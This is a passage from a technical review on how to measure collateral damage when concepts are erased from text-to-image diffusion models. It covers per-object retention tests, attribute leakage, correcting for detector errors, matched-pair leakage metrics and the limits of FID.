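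Ren and colleagues measured this damage by writing each prompt in two versions, one with the target and one without. The edited model generated images from the full version, and CLIP scored how well those images matched the shortened one. For every method and every kind of target, the scores were lower than for ordinary captions that never mentioned the target. Since the two sets of captions differed, they repeated the comparison using the shortened versions as prompts, and the pattern was the same. But an image that still shows the target, such as Iron Man, presumably also matches the shortened caption less well, so a failed suppression can look like damage to the rest of the image.

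### Checking the other objects one by one

HUB's test, called selective alignment, counts objects instead. Moon and colleagues take 1,000 of the prompts they wrote for each target. A language model lists every physical object a prompt mentions except the target and writes a question about each. A vision-language model then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. One prompt has Sonic, the video game hedgehog, wearing sunglasses on a rock beside a lake with a fish in it, so the questions would cover the sunglasses, rock, lake and fish.

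The table shows the scores next to how often each model still drew the target. Both columns are averages over celebrities, painting styles and cartoon or game characters.

| Model | Target still present | Other things present |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.0% | 56.4% |
| Concept Ablation | 25.5% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 13.3% | 57.7% |
| SLD | 19.1% | 56.9% |
| MACE | 8.3% | 56.6% |
| ESD | 7.7% | 54.8% |
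| SA | 12.1% | 50.8% |
| Receler | 2.4% | 49.7% |

Receler came last, although Huang and colleagues had published examples in which it removed a car and left the background unchanged. A method can produce a few good examples and still score poorly on average, and HUB doesn't test objects such as cars.

The averages also hide large differences between targets. ESD and MACE both cut Buzz Lightyear's appearances to 1.2% of images, so a test of the target alone would have rated them the same. But the other things in the prompts appeared in 65.7% of cases with MACE and only 29.8% with ESD, compared with 54.2% for the base model.

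Some of the questions have no clear right answer, such as whether Sonic's sunglasses should stay when Sonic is removed. Concept Ablation, as Moon and colleagues set it up, turns cartoon characters into a generic "animated character", which can still wear sunglasses. A method that replaces Sonic with nothing leaves nobody to wear them. This may partly explain why Concept Ablation scored best. Scoring things the target wears or holds separately from the rock and the lake would be fairer. The questions also check only whether a thing is present, so a red sofa that turns grey would still pass.

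### Why some edited models beat the base model

Four of the seven edited models scored higher than the base model, which is odd for a measure of damage. Moon and colleagues suggest that the target competes with everything else in the picture. The base model has to draw Pikachu as well as the umbrella and the rain, while the edited model has to draw only the umbrella and the rain.

Pikachu fits this explanation well. The base model drew only 37.1% of the other things in Pikachu prompts, and MACE raised this to 73.4%. But if competition were the only effect, the methods that remove the target most often should gain the most, and Receler, which removed it most often, had the lowest score. Suppression probably both makes room for other things and damages the model's ability to draw them, and the score measures only the net effect.

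Competition for room also can't easily explain the results for painting styles, because a style doesn't take up part of the picture. Concept Ablation nevertheless raised the score for all ten painters. The two largest gains were for Mondrian (34.5% to 40.9%) and Picasso (54.2% to 60.4%), whose styles can make an ordinary jug hard to recognise. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the vision-language model, which probably recognises a jug more easily once the style is gone.

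The result for celebrities is also puzzling. Concept Ablation replaced them with a "middle aged man" or "middle aged woman", so the picture presumably still contained a person, yet the score rose from 55.5% to 58.7%. Perhaps the base model tends to draw famous people in close-up, which leaves less of the surroundings in view. Moon and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

### Deleting the target from the prompt

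The base model's picture of a cat on a sofa is the wrong standard for judging the sofa, because the cat may be hiding it or crowding it out. A better standard is what the base model draws when nobody mentions a cat. The tester therefore needs three prompts: "a sleeping cat", "a cat asleep on a red sofa" and "a red sofa". Suppose that both models generate images from all three, with these invented results:

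| Prompt | What the detector looks for | Base model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sleeping cat | cat | 98% | 4% |
| a cat asleep on a red sofa | cat | 95% | 6% |
| a cat asleep on a red sofa | red sofa | 70% | 78% |
| a red sofa | red sofa | 96% | 94% |

The edited model draws a red sofa 78% of the time when the prompt also mentions a cat, 18 points below the base model's 96% when it doesn't have to draw a cat. Two of those points are ordinary damage to sofas, which a control prompt would also reveal (96% to 94%). The other 16 points are lost only when the prompt mentions a cat (94% to 78%), and separate prompts miss this damage. Comparing the models on the mixed prompt alone also misses it, and makes the edited model seem better at sofas, with a gain of 8 points.

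Ren and colleagues' pairs already include the prompts needed for this comparison. They used the shortened prompt in each pair mainly as a caption to score images against, but a tester can also give it to the base model and measure how often each object appears.

The comparison needs some care:

- **The wording has to make sense without the target.** One of Ren and colleagues' templates has a celebrity dancing in the rain, and the shortened version is just "dancing in the rain". "A person dancing in the rain" would be clearer.
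- **The replacement matters.** If the method is meant to turn cats into some other animal, the fair comparison is "an animal asleep on a red sofa", because the other animal also takes up room.
- **Images from different prompts are not matched pairs.** The same seed can produce a completely different layout when the prompt changes, so the tester should compare rates, not individual pictures.
- **The sofa's score means little by itself.** The tester should also report how many images contain a red sofa and no cat, which is what the developer wants.

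Mixed prompts need screening too. The test set for *Mosaic* (2026), which suppresses several concepts at once, has scenes that contain all the targets. A language model lists the other things in each scene, and the developers discard prompts in which it finds none. It also makes sense to discard prompts whose background objects the base model rarely draws, such as a sofa that is usually missing even when the prompt is just "a red sofa".

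### When the colour moves to something else

The sofa may still appear but take on a property that belonged to the target. Saha and colleagues tested for this in SEE with prompts that name two objects and give an attribute to the first, such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". They suppressed the first object (the couch) and checked whether the attribute had moved to the second, producing a blue potted plant.

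This happened in 35.0% of the base model's images, according to CLIP, since image generators often mix up which adjective goes with which noun. After suppression, the figure rose to between 52.1% (UCE) and 61.1% (SPM, which adds small adapters to the model). Three question-answering models gave similar results, as did tests on two other versions of Stable Diffusion.

Saha and colleagues also split the results by type of attribute for four of the six methods:

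| Attribute | Base model | Edited models | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 55.3% | 66.5% to 76.0% | 11 to 21 |
| Colour | 20.4% | 45.5% to 50.1% | 25 to 30 |
| Material | 30.2% | 39.8% to 60.3% | 10 to 30 |

They conclude that size changes most. Size does have the highest rates after suppression, but its rates were also far higher beforehand, and it is hard to say whether a doughnut in a picture is "large". Colour is easier to judge, and its rate more than doubled with every method.

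One possible cause is that the model ignores "couch", which leaves "blue" with only the plant to describe. But this can't be the only cause. When Saha and colleagues suppressed "couch" with UCE and used the prompt for a large couch and a doughnut, CLIP found a large couch in 64.6% of images and a large doughnut in 74.1%, so at least 38.7% contained both. The base model drew a large doughnut in only 32.0% of images, with or without a large couch. The attribute therefore spread to the doughnut more often even when the couch was still there.

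Running two extra prompts on the unedited model would help separate the causes. "A potted plant" shows how often the model draws a blue one unprompted, perhaps because the pot is blue. "A blue object and a potted plant" shows how often the colour spreads to the plant when the noun it describes is vague. If the plant turns blue about as often as it does after suppression, the edit itself is probably not the cause.

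In *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme example when they ran SEE's test on Semantic Surgery, a steering method that subtracts the target from the encoded prompt. The target's attribute appeared on the other object in 82.2% of images. In one image, from a prompt for a yellow car and a green tree, the car disappeared and the tree turned yellow. The researchers' own method, HGSS, reduced the rate to 38.3%, close to the base model's 35.0%. It encodes the prompt a second time with the target blanked out and moves the original encoding towards the result. It also adjusts the encoding during the early denoising steps, so that "green" stays with "tree".

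The 38.3% may make HGSS look better than it is, because a model that fails to draw the tree can't draw a yellow one. In a separate SEE test, HGSS preserved only 30.0% of the concepts it should have kept. Dai and colleagues warn that this figure isn't comparable with those for methods that edit weights, because they chose the concepts differently, but it is low enough to raise the question of whether HGSS drew the tree at all. The tester should check that the image contains a tree before checking the tree's colour.

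### What attention maps can show

To find out how attributes move, Saha and colleagues used attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the unfinished image draws on a particular word. They used a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird. Before they suppressed "bench", the map for "wooden" was strongest on the bench. Afterwards it was strongest on the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

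The map links the bird's appearance to a particular word in the prompt. Without it, the wooden look could be an accident of the starting noise. But the map doesn't prove that the shift in attention caused the change. The picture and the map develop together, so once a bird starts to look wooden, that region may draw more on "wooden" as a result. An attention map also leaves out the words' value vectors, which methods such as UCE change too. The published maps are only a handful of examples, so they can't show how often attention shifts without a visible effect, or how often an attribute moves without a shift in attention.

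A stronger test is to change the attention and see whether the picture changes. Dai and colleagues come close to this. When they added only the part of HGSS that keeps adjectives with their nouns, the rate for Semantic Surgery fell from 82.2% to 72.0%. That part also does other things, such as replacing some of the encoding, so the improvement may not all come from attention. The other part of HGSS, which improves the choice of words to remove, lowered the rate much further by itself, to 42.4%.

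Saha and colleagues also mapped attention for the target's own name. When suppression worked, the attention stayed in one place. When it failed and the couch still appeared, the attention to "couch" was scattered across the image, including the background. Methods that failed more often had more scattered attention on average. The comparison covers only six methods and doesn't explain how the couch gets drawn. The other words in the prompt may be enough to produce it, as with the puppy in the MACE experiments.

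### Styles and harmful content

For a cat on a sofa, it is fairly clear what suppression should remove and what it should keep, and Konovalova and colleagues can measure changes outside the target's region. A painting style has no such region. If the prompt is for a snow-covered mountain in the style of Monet, suppressing the style should remove the brushwork and keep the mountain, but people may disagree about the soft colours or the hazy light.

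Objects are therefore the safest thing to score. One of HUB's prompts for Cézanne's style describes a tabletop with a cracked jug, some rosemary and a worn book, all of which should still be there after the style is suppressed. Deleting the style from the comparison prompt may lead the base model to produce a photograph, in which the jug is easier to recognise. "A painting of a tabletop" is a better comparison if the edited model still produces paintings.

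Broad harmful categories are harder still. Moon and colleagues left them out of the selective alignment test because such content tends to affect the whole prompt. One of their violence prompts describes a city under aerial bombardment, with burning skyscrapers and people running away. Without the violence, the city should presumably remain, but it isn't obvious whether the flames or the fleeing people should.

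Ren and colleagues included harmful content and nudity, and removed the unwanted part of each prompt by hand. This works best when the harmful part is easy to separate. If the prompt describes a naked woman reading by a window with a blue vase on the sill, the image should still show the woman, book, window and vase, but the woman should be clothed. For less obvious cases, two people could shorten each prompt independently, and the tester could keep only the prompts on which they agree. The result would then apply only to scenes with a separable harmful part, so a scene such as a bombed city would need a different test.

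## Deciding whether an image shows the concept

Almost every percentage so far depends on a detector, which can miss a concept that is present or report one that is absent. Sensitivity is the share of images with the concept that the detector marks as having it, and specificity is the share of images without the concept that it marks as lacking it. A detector that misses cats in images from target prompts makes the suppression look more thorough than it is, and one that misses lynxes in images from control prompts makes it look more harmful than it is.

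If the detector makes the same mistakes on images from the original and edited models, comparing the two models removes some of the error. The comparison is much less reliable if the detector makes more mistakes on the edited model's images.

| Detector | What goes in | What comes out | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | an image | labels from a fixed list | has no label for many concepts; misreads images unlike its training data |
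| CLIP | an image and a set of captions | a similarity score for each caption | the answer changes with the captions or the threshold |
| Vision-language model | an image, a question and sometimes reference images | an answer in words | overlooks details and distortions; depends on the wording of the question |
| Person | an image and a question | an answer | slow and expensive; people disagree about vague concepts |

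### Fixed labels and free captions

EMMA uses a different trained classifier for each category. ML-Decoder detects COCO's everyday objects, and other classifiers identify celebrities' faces, painting styles and company logos. COCO includes cats but no tigers or lynxes, so a tester can't use ML-Decoder to check the most obvious neighbours of "cat". The classifier might label a tiger as a cat, which would make a successful control image look like a failed suppression.

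Wei and colleagues found randomly chosen logos in only 43.5% of the base model's images. As with the WikiArt styles, the generator may have failed to draw them or the classifier may have missed them, and someone has to look at the images to find out which.

Classifiers can also become outdated. *EPIC* (2026) presents a method for making generators follow prompts more closely. It used GenEval, an older benchmark whose detection software often fails to recognise objects in newer generators' images. GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 of EPIC's images that the software had marked as wrong and classified 190 as correct. It did not recheck the images that had passed, so the audit could only raise the score.

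CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so the tester supplies captions and either takes the highest-scoring one or accepts all those above a threshold. This makes it possible to test for lynxes, but the choice of captions can affect the result. In EraseBench, Amara and colleagues found that CLIP recognised 98% of the base model's Nubian goats but only 37% of its images for plain "goat". The generator can evidently draw goats, so the breed captions may have competed with the general one.

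The results for seals are odder still, because CLIP recognised a seal in 53% of the base model's images and in 74% after UCE had suppressed "seal". The edit may have made the animals vaguer, so that the label "seal" fitted them better than "harbor seal". Whatever the cause, 53% is a poor baseline for measuring the suppression.

### Asking a vision-language model

Question-answering models can check details that a list of labels leaves out. *TIFA* (2023), an early benchmark of this kind, has 25,000 questions about the contents of images from 4,000 prompts. HUB uses a vision-language model to detect cartoon characters and painting styles, and classifiers trained to detect celebrities and harmful content.

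HUB instructs the model to describe the target's features in three reference images before looking for them in the test image. The model should answer "yes" only if there is no doubt, and "idk" (I don't know) if the resemblance is partial. It can also answer "wrong" if none of the reference images shows the target.

Moon and colleagues tested two models in this role and report "accuracies" of about 76% to 85%, which are actually sensitivities. The table lists them alongside the false-alarm rates (100% minus the specificity).

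| Vision-language model | Characters found | False alarms for characters | Styles found | False alarms for styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 83.2% | 1.5% | 82.5% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.1% | 0.5% | 76.1% | 9.9% |

Detection rates varied widely by model and art style, which the averages don't show. InternVL detected 92% of the Expressionist images and 73% of those in the style of ukiyo-e, Japanese woodblock prints. Qwen detected 58% of the Expressionist images and 96% of the ukiyo-e ones. The test covered only five Disney characters and five art movements, and Mickey Mouse is the only one of these ten among HUB's targets. None of the test images came from an edited model.

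Moon and colleagues accept that the scores may be imperfect in absolute terms but believe the scores still show the relative differences between methods. That is reasonable if the detector makes the same errors on every method's images, which their test didn't cover.

Newer studies suggest that vision-language models are fairly good at simple questions about what an image contains. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult prompts, automatic verdicts matched the majority answer of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 questions that required specific evidence from the image, agreement was 68.4% when the model answered directly and 91.5% when it had to base its answer on that evidence. *UniGenBench++* (2025) reports lower agreement, 83%, between its automatic evaluator and the majority of five people. Cohen's kappa was 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

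*DifFRACT* (2026) is closer to suppression because it alters a generator's internal signals and examines how the picture changes. A vision-language model and a human annotator each compared the altered image with the original from the same seed. They agreed at least 81% of the time on questions about colour, but only 63% of the time on whether a reflection had disappeared. In one set of 85 images, the annotator classified the reflection as gone in 44 and the model in only 16, and errors of this kind would hide leakage.

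Judging how strongly an image shows a concept is harder than judging whether it shows the concept at all. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of cultural values in generated images, the automatic judge agreed reasonably well with people on whether a value was present (kappa 0.65). When asked which of two images expressed a value more strongly, the majority of people answered "about the same" for 30 of 60 pairs, while the majority of vision-language models did so for only 5. The models agreed with one another on 74% of these judgments, but the kappa between their majority answers and people's was only 0.15. Automatic detectors can evidently share the same error, so the similar results from SEE's four detectors are weaker support than four independent checks would be.

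Automatic judges tend to overlook distortions. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a vision-language model's ratings of how well images matched their prompts followed people's ratings closely, but the model scored images with visual defects too highly. *DynEval* (2026) found that popular automatic evaluations often give high scores to distorted images. The tester therefore needs a separate score for image quality.

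### Do detectors work worse on edited images?

Wei and colleagues tested this when they chose a detector for EMMA's objects. They suppressed "bicycle", "backpack", "cat" and "fire hydrant" with MACE, UCE and ESD, and took 50 images for each combination of object and method. They labelled all the COCO objects in these images by hand and compared their labels with those from three detectors. They did the same with 50 base-model images per object.

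| Detector | Agreement on base-model images | Agreement on edited-model images |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder | 0.970 | 0.678 |
| CLIP | 0.965 | 0.507 |
| ShareGPT4V | 1.000 | 0.368 |

All three detectors did much worse on the edited models' images, and Wei and colleagues chose ML-Decoder because it did best. The measure they call accuracy is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that the person and the detector share by the number that either of them used. Extra labels lower the score as well as missed ones, so the figures don't mean that ML-Decoder misses a third of the objects. In their example, the person listed a person, a handbag and a backpack. ML-Decoder found all three but added a suitcase, so it scored 3/4 even though it was right about the backpack.

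ShareGPT4V's low score may be partly due to how it was used. The model wrote a long caption, and the COCO objects were then extracted from it. In one example, the caption mentioned a woman, but "person" was missing from the extracted list. Asking the model directly about each object might have worked better.

The prompts also differed. The base model's images came only from direct requests such as "an image of cat", while the edited models' images also came from descriptions that avoid the name. Descriptions probably produce busier scenes, which are harder to label completely. Without base-model images from the same descriptions, it is unclear how much of the fall editing caused.

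The study covers only four objects, and every prompt asked for the suppressed object. After a successful suppression, such prompts may produce images whose contents are hard to name. The results are a good reason to check the detector on control images from both models, but they don't provide its error rates on those images.

### How detector errors can look like leakage

Suppose a developer suppresses "cat", and both models draw a recognisable lynx in 90% of the control images. The suppression has not reduced the number of lynxes at all. The detector's specificity is 0.98 for both models, but its sensitivity falls from 0.95 on the base model's images to 0.80 on the edited model's, perhaps because the fur now looks slightly odd. The rate it reports is

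measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

For the two models, this gives

base model: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 85.7%

edited model: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 72.2%.

The tester measures a loss of 13.5 points, although the true loss is zero. MACE lost 15.1 points on similar objects in EMMA. That loss may well be real, but a change in the detector's sensitivity could produce one about as large.

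Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the correction recovers the right answer for both models:

base model: (0.857 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.837 / 0.93 = 90%

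edited model: (0.722 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.702 / 0.78 = 90%.

To use the formula, the tester needs people to label a sample of images so that the detector's sensitivity and specificity can be estimated. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also show when the uncorrected rate is too high or too low. With the base model's error rates in the example, it is too low when the true rate is above 29% and too high when the true rate is below that. Control concepts will usually be above 29%, and a well-suppressed target will be below it. The detector can therefore make the controls look worse than they are and the suppression look less complete than it is.

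The tester must estimate the error rates separately for each model. Applying the base model's rates to the edited model's images would give a corrected figure of 0.702 / 0.93 = 75.5% and a false loss of 14.5 points, which is worse than with no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when language models graded other language models' answers. On biology questions, using a shared correction for two models reversed the sign of the difference between them, with high apparent confidence.

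Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model. This value is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a coin toss. It is also the denominator of the correction formula, so the corrected rate becomes unstable when the value is near 0. In the example, it falls from 0.93 to 0.78, which would give the tester reason not to share a correction between models.

The labelled images also need to resemble the ones being scored. In HUB's results for painting styles, InternVL raised false alarms on 4.7% of the test images but detected the target style in only 3.8% of images from models edited with Receler. The formula then gives a rate of about −1%, which is impossible. InternVL presumably raised fewer false alarms on Receler's images than on the test images, so its published error rates don't apply to them.

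Even with suitable labels, the correction adds uncertainty. Suppose people label 200 of the edited model's lynx images, chosen at random, and the detector scores a practically unlimited number. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected rate of 90% a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The share of lynxes among the 200 labelled images has a margin of about 4 points, so the tester would get a more precise estimate from the labels alone.

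Prediction-powered inference, which Fiedler also tested, combines the two sources:

rate among labelled images + λ × (detector's rate on all images − detector's rate on labelled images).

The tester chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, which in this example would shrink the margin to about 3.5 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when one set of labels can serve many control concepts. Sharing labels requires the detector to be equally accurate on all of those concepts, and a detector that rarely misses a bicycle may often miss a lynx.

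### When CLIP does every job

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use CLIP's text encoder to encode prompts. HUB also uses CLIP to choose a target's neighbours, EraseBench uses it to evaluate the images, and SEE uses it to measure how close concepts are and to evaluate the images. When one model is used for several of these tasks, its errors can produce a pattern that looks like a real effect.

Suppose an edit meant to suppress "cat" makes every animal slightly blurry, to the same degree. If CLIP scores pictures of panthers and cats similarly, a little blur may be enough to make "cat" the best caption for a panther. An elephant with the same blur would still be closest to "elephant". The CLIP scores would show more damage near the target, even though the blur was equal. A tester who had also used CLIP to choose panthers as a neighbour might take this as confirmation that the edit does most damage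 to concepts close to the target.

CLIP can also miss real damage. If it is insensitive to a visual feature, it may fail to identify a neighbour that shares that feature with the target, and then fail to detect the feature's loss in the edited model's images.

The circularity probably doesn't explain most of the reported damage. SEE's three question-answering models gave similar overall results to CLIP, and Amara and colleagues also found losses using Gecko, a question-answering score. But overall agreement doesn't show that damage really increases with closeness to the target. To test this, a researcher could measure distances with CLIP and have people judge the images, or choose the neighbours by hand and use an unrelated detector to check the images.

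### What people can settle

Human judgments are the usual standard for checking a detector, but the question raters are asked has to match the claim. To compare the base model with UCE in EraseBench, Amara and colleagues showed 11 participants from their own institution 50 pairs of images each, with the two images in random order. All the prompts were for concepts that should have survived the erasure. For each pair, participants chose which image had better overall quality, which had fewer distortions and which better matched the text, or answered "neutral".

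People preferred the base model's images most clearly on quality and distortions, and were closer to neutral on how well the images matched the text. Nine other people made similar comparisons for AdvUnlearn and also mostly preferred the base model's images.

The study supports the claim that suppression makes some pictures look worse. It can't show CLIP's sensitivity or specificity, because participants didn't have to say whether the prompted concept was present. Both pictures might show a recognisable tiger, or neither might. The 1,650 answers about UCE came from only 11 people, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of answers from a larger group. Colleagues of the researchers may not judge images as ordinary users would. The study also covered only two of the five methods in EraseBench.

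To estimate the detector's error rates, a tester should draw random images from both models, including ones the detector passed and ones it failed, and shuffle them so that raters can't tell which model made each one. Asking raters "What animal is this?" is better than asking "Is this a lynx?", which may encourage them to accept a doubtful picture. At least two people should label each image independently. If they often disagree about whether an animal is a lynx or a cat, the disagreement is worth reporting, since using their labels to correct the detector's results can't remove that ambiguity.

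## Turning matched images into a measure of leakage

Once a detector or a person has checked every control image, the tester can compare the base and edited models image by image. SEE allows this because Saha and colleagues ran both models on every prompt with the same random seeds, which produced 20,224 matched pairs for each edited model.

Matching removes two sources of chance. Some prompts are harder than others, and some starting noise leads to a poor picture with either model. If the two models use different seeds and the edited model happens to get worse ones, its poorer pictures look like damage from the edit.

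Matching doesn't guarantee comparable pictures, though. The early denoising steps determine the layout, so an edit that slightly affects them can turn a lynx on a rock into a lynx in a forest. The pair may then have little more in common than two images from different seeds. Detector errors also don't cancel if they are more frequent on the edited model's images.

The generation settings have to match too. Wei and colleagues report that in EMMA, Concept Ablation ran with more denoising steps than the base model and used about twice as much computation per image. A difference between the two models' images could therefore come from the suppression or from the extra steps. Running the base model with the same number of steps would show which one caused it.

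### Four outcomes for each pair

Suppose a developer has suppressed "cat", and the tester has 400 matched pairs for neighbours such as lynxes and 400 for unrelated concepts such as bicycles. The tester sorts the pairs by whether each image shows the prompted concept. These counts are invented:

| Outcome | Neighbours | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Both images show the concept | 285 | 372 |
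| Only the base model's image shows it (lost) | 75 | 10 |
| Only the edited model's image shows it (gained) | 15 | 6 |
| Neither image shows it | 25 | 12 |

The simplest summary is the net drop:

net drop = (lost − gained) / all pairs.

The net drop measures how much less often a user who asks for a lynx will get one. For neighbours it is (75 − 15) / 400, or 15 percentage points, because the base model drew the concept in 90% of images and the edited model in 75%. For unrelated concepts it is (10 − 6) / 400, or 1 point.

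It can also hide a lot of disruption. If the edit had spoiled 75 pictures and repaired 75 others, the net drop would be zero. The loss rate counts only the pictures that were right before:

loss rate = lost / (both + lost).

This gives 75 / 360, or 20.8%, for neighbours and 10 / 382, or 2.6%, for unrelated concepts.

The loss rate tends to exaggerate the damage. A harmless edit could change every layout, as if the tester had picked new seeds. The edited model would still draw the neighbours correctly 90% of the time, but its failures would fall on different seeds, so about 10% of the pictures that were right before would now be wrong. For a concept that the base model draws correctly only 60% of the time, such as the oboe, the loss rate would be about 40% without any damage. The net drop avoids this problem because the pictures gained offset the pictures lost.

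The gained pairs give a rough idea of how much reshuffling occurred. In the example, the base model failed on 40 neighbour pairs, and the edited model succeeded on 15 of them. Some of the 75 losses are therefore probably due to chance as well. The net drop is the better headline figure, with the loss rate and all four counts published beside it.

Without the four counts, readers can only put limits on the loss rate. As measured by CLIP, the share of SEE's preserved concepts that appeared fell from 92.2% with the base model to 66.9% with UCE, a net drop of 25.3 points. The loss rate could be as low as 27%, if UCE corrected none of the base model's failures, or as high as 36%, if all of UCE's failures were pictures the base model had got right.

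A pair in the "both" row may still contain damage. In the Pikachu example from Moon and colleagues, the discoloured banana from MACE would count as retained if the detector only tested for the presence of a banana.

### Subtracting the general damage

As with EMMA's similar and random objects, the tester can subtract one net drop from the other to find how much of the neighbours' loss comes from their closeness to the target:

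neighbour excess = neighbour drop − unrelated drop.

In the example this is 15 − 1 = 14 points. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. It assumes that general damage lowers both groups' scores by the same number of points. This may be false if the base model draws the neighbours less reliably than the unrelated concepts, since weakly learned concepts seem to be more fragile. The assumption is safer if the unrelated concepts are ones the base model draws about as reliably as the neighbours.

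The excess is useful for diagnosis but misleading as a score. For EMMA's objects, with random objects as the unrelated group, it is 13.3 points for ESD, 12.3 for MACE, 7.5 for UCE and −5.4 for FMN. Ranking by excess would therefore put FMN first, although it damaged random objects more than any other method did. The same problem occurs with painting styles, where UCE reduced recognition of similar painters by 38.5 points and of random painters by 27.8. The excess is only 10.7 points because the subtraction removes nearly three quarters of the loss for similar painters. The tester should publish both drops along with the difference.

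Calculating the drop for each concept before averaging also helps, because an average can hide severe damage to a single neighbouring concept. All these figures need a margin of error.

### Measuring change without a detector

Detectors tend to overlook distortions, and some concepts have no good detector. Both problems call for measures that compare the two images in a pair directly. Three are common:

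- **LPIPS** passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's responses at each position. Its developers fitted it to people's judgments of which images look more alike. Because it works position by position, it gives a large distance when a lynx moves to the other side of the picture. The ESD paper was among those that used it.
- **CLIP distance** turns each whole image into one embedding and measures the angle between the two. It mostly reflects things that a caption might mention, so it can miss a change in the texture of fur.
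- **DINO distance** works in the same way but uses a network trained on images without captions. It tends to be more sensitive to the shape and texture of a particular object.

None of these measures can distinguish damage from harmless change. If the lynx now faces left or sits in a different forest, the distance may be large even though a user would be just as happy with the new picture. The raw distance therefore needs a baseline.

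One comparison is a harmless edit of about the same size. The tester could use the same method to redirect a made-up word that appears in none of the prompts, and adjust its strength until the weights have changed by as much in total as they did when the developer suppressed "cat". For a steering method, the equivalent is to push the network's signals equally far in a random direction. The distances that this edit produces are the noise floor, the amount of change to expect from disturbing the model at all. With invented LPIPS distances, the result might look like this:

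| Edit | Neighbours | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "cat" | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Harmless edit of similar size | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Difference | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Compared with the floor, almost all of the 0.31 distance for bicycles looks like ordinary disturbance, while the neighbours have changed by clearly more than that. The bicycle distance might seem alarming without this comparison.

The tester has to check that the "harmless" edit is harmless by confirming that the model still draws the controls as often and as well as before. Trying several such edits is better than trying one, because two weight changes of equal size can affect the images very differently. A second useful comparison is the distance between two base-model images with the same prompt and different seeds. If the matched pairs are about that far apart, sharing a seed no longer makes the images much more similar.

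Even a distance well above the floor does not prove harm, since every lynx may only have become paler. But sorting the pairs by distance is a quick way to find the ones people should look at first.

### Scores for distortion and beauty

Another approach is to score each image separately and compare the scores within pairs. For EraseBench, Amara and colleagues used RAHF (Rich Automatic Human Feedback), a model trained on human ratings. RAHF gives each image an artefact score, where higher is better, and an aesthetic score for how attractive it is. The artefact score is the distortion score given earlier for UCE's tigers and other animals. RAHF also maps the regions that look wrong. The table lists the artefact score first, then the aesthetic score, for images of concepts related to each target.

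| Target | Base model | UCE | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 87.7 / 80.9 | 72.4 / 73.8 | 73.5 / 71.8 | 74.6 / 72.3 |
| Goat | 83.2 / 78.4 | 75.0 / 74.2 | 72.0 / 73.4 | 69.8 / 70.1 |
| Goldfish | 84.2 / 78.2 | 74.6 / 72.2 | 72.6 / 75.3 | 71.9 / 72.5 |
| Lock | 85.2 / 76.7 | 78.9 / 78.5 | 72.8 / 77.2 | 66.2 / 76.8 |

The artefact score fell in every case, by between 6 and 19 points. The aesthetic score fell for the three animals but rose slightly when "lock" was suppressed, where the related concept was a key. A picture of a mangled key can evidently still have pleasant light and colours, so the aesthetic score alone would not have revealed the damage.

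A tester who measures only distortion can also reach a different conclusion about the damage from one who measures only recognition. CLIP recognised a key in 98% of the base model's images, 72% of AdvUnlearn's and 50% of MACE's, but AdvUnlearn had the lower, and so worse, artefact score. MACE more often failed to draw a key, and some of its images may have scored well because they showed something else without obvious distortions. After AdvUnlearn suppressed "cat", CLIP still recognised tigers in 99% of images, although the artefact score for similar animals had fallen by 13 points.

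Amara and colleagues also tried suppressing several concepts at once. When they suppressed a target together with its synonyms, such as "cat" with "kitten", the average artefact score for similar concepts was 78.3, compared with 71.9 for the target alone (higher scores mean fewer distortions). Adding unrelated targets instead gave 71.4. It isn't obvious why suppressing synonyms as well should cause fewer distortions.

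Amara and colleagues didn't use RAHF for painters because its developers had not trained it to judge artistic style, and Picasso's deliberate distortions would presumably score badly. RAHF also doesn't check whether the distorted animal is the one named in the prompt.

On prompts for concepts that should have survived, the base model scored 77.6% on Gecko, a question-answering score, compared with 74.3% for UCE, 68.6% for AdvUnlearn and 67.9% for MACE. This kind of score gives partial credit, so comparing a matched pair of images can show that the edited model kept the tiger and the mountains but lost the blue sky.

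### Why FID can miss leakage

The most widely used measure of a generator's quality, the Fréchet inception distance or FID, makes no use of pairs. It passes every image through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records 2,048 numbers that describe the image's features. For each of two sets of images, it then calculates the mean m of these features and their covariance C, a table of how the features vary together. The distance between the sets is

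FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. The first part compares the average images and the second compares how varied the sets are. Usually one set is generated and the other consists of real photographs.

FID does not depend on which prompt produced which image. If an edited model drew a bicycle for every lynx prompt and a lynx for every bicycle prompt, its FID would stay the same. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) proposes a version that includes the prompt, and shows that combining FID with a CLIP score is not a reliable fix. A combination tuned on COCO ranked images with 60% accuracy on that dataset but only 30% on another.

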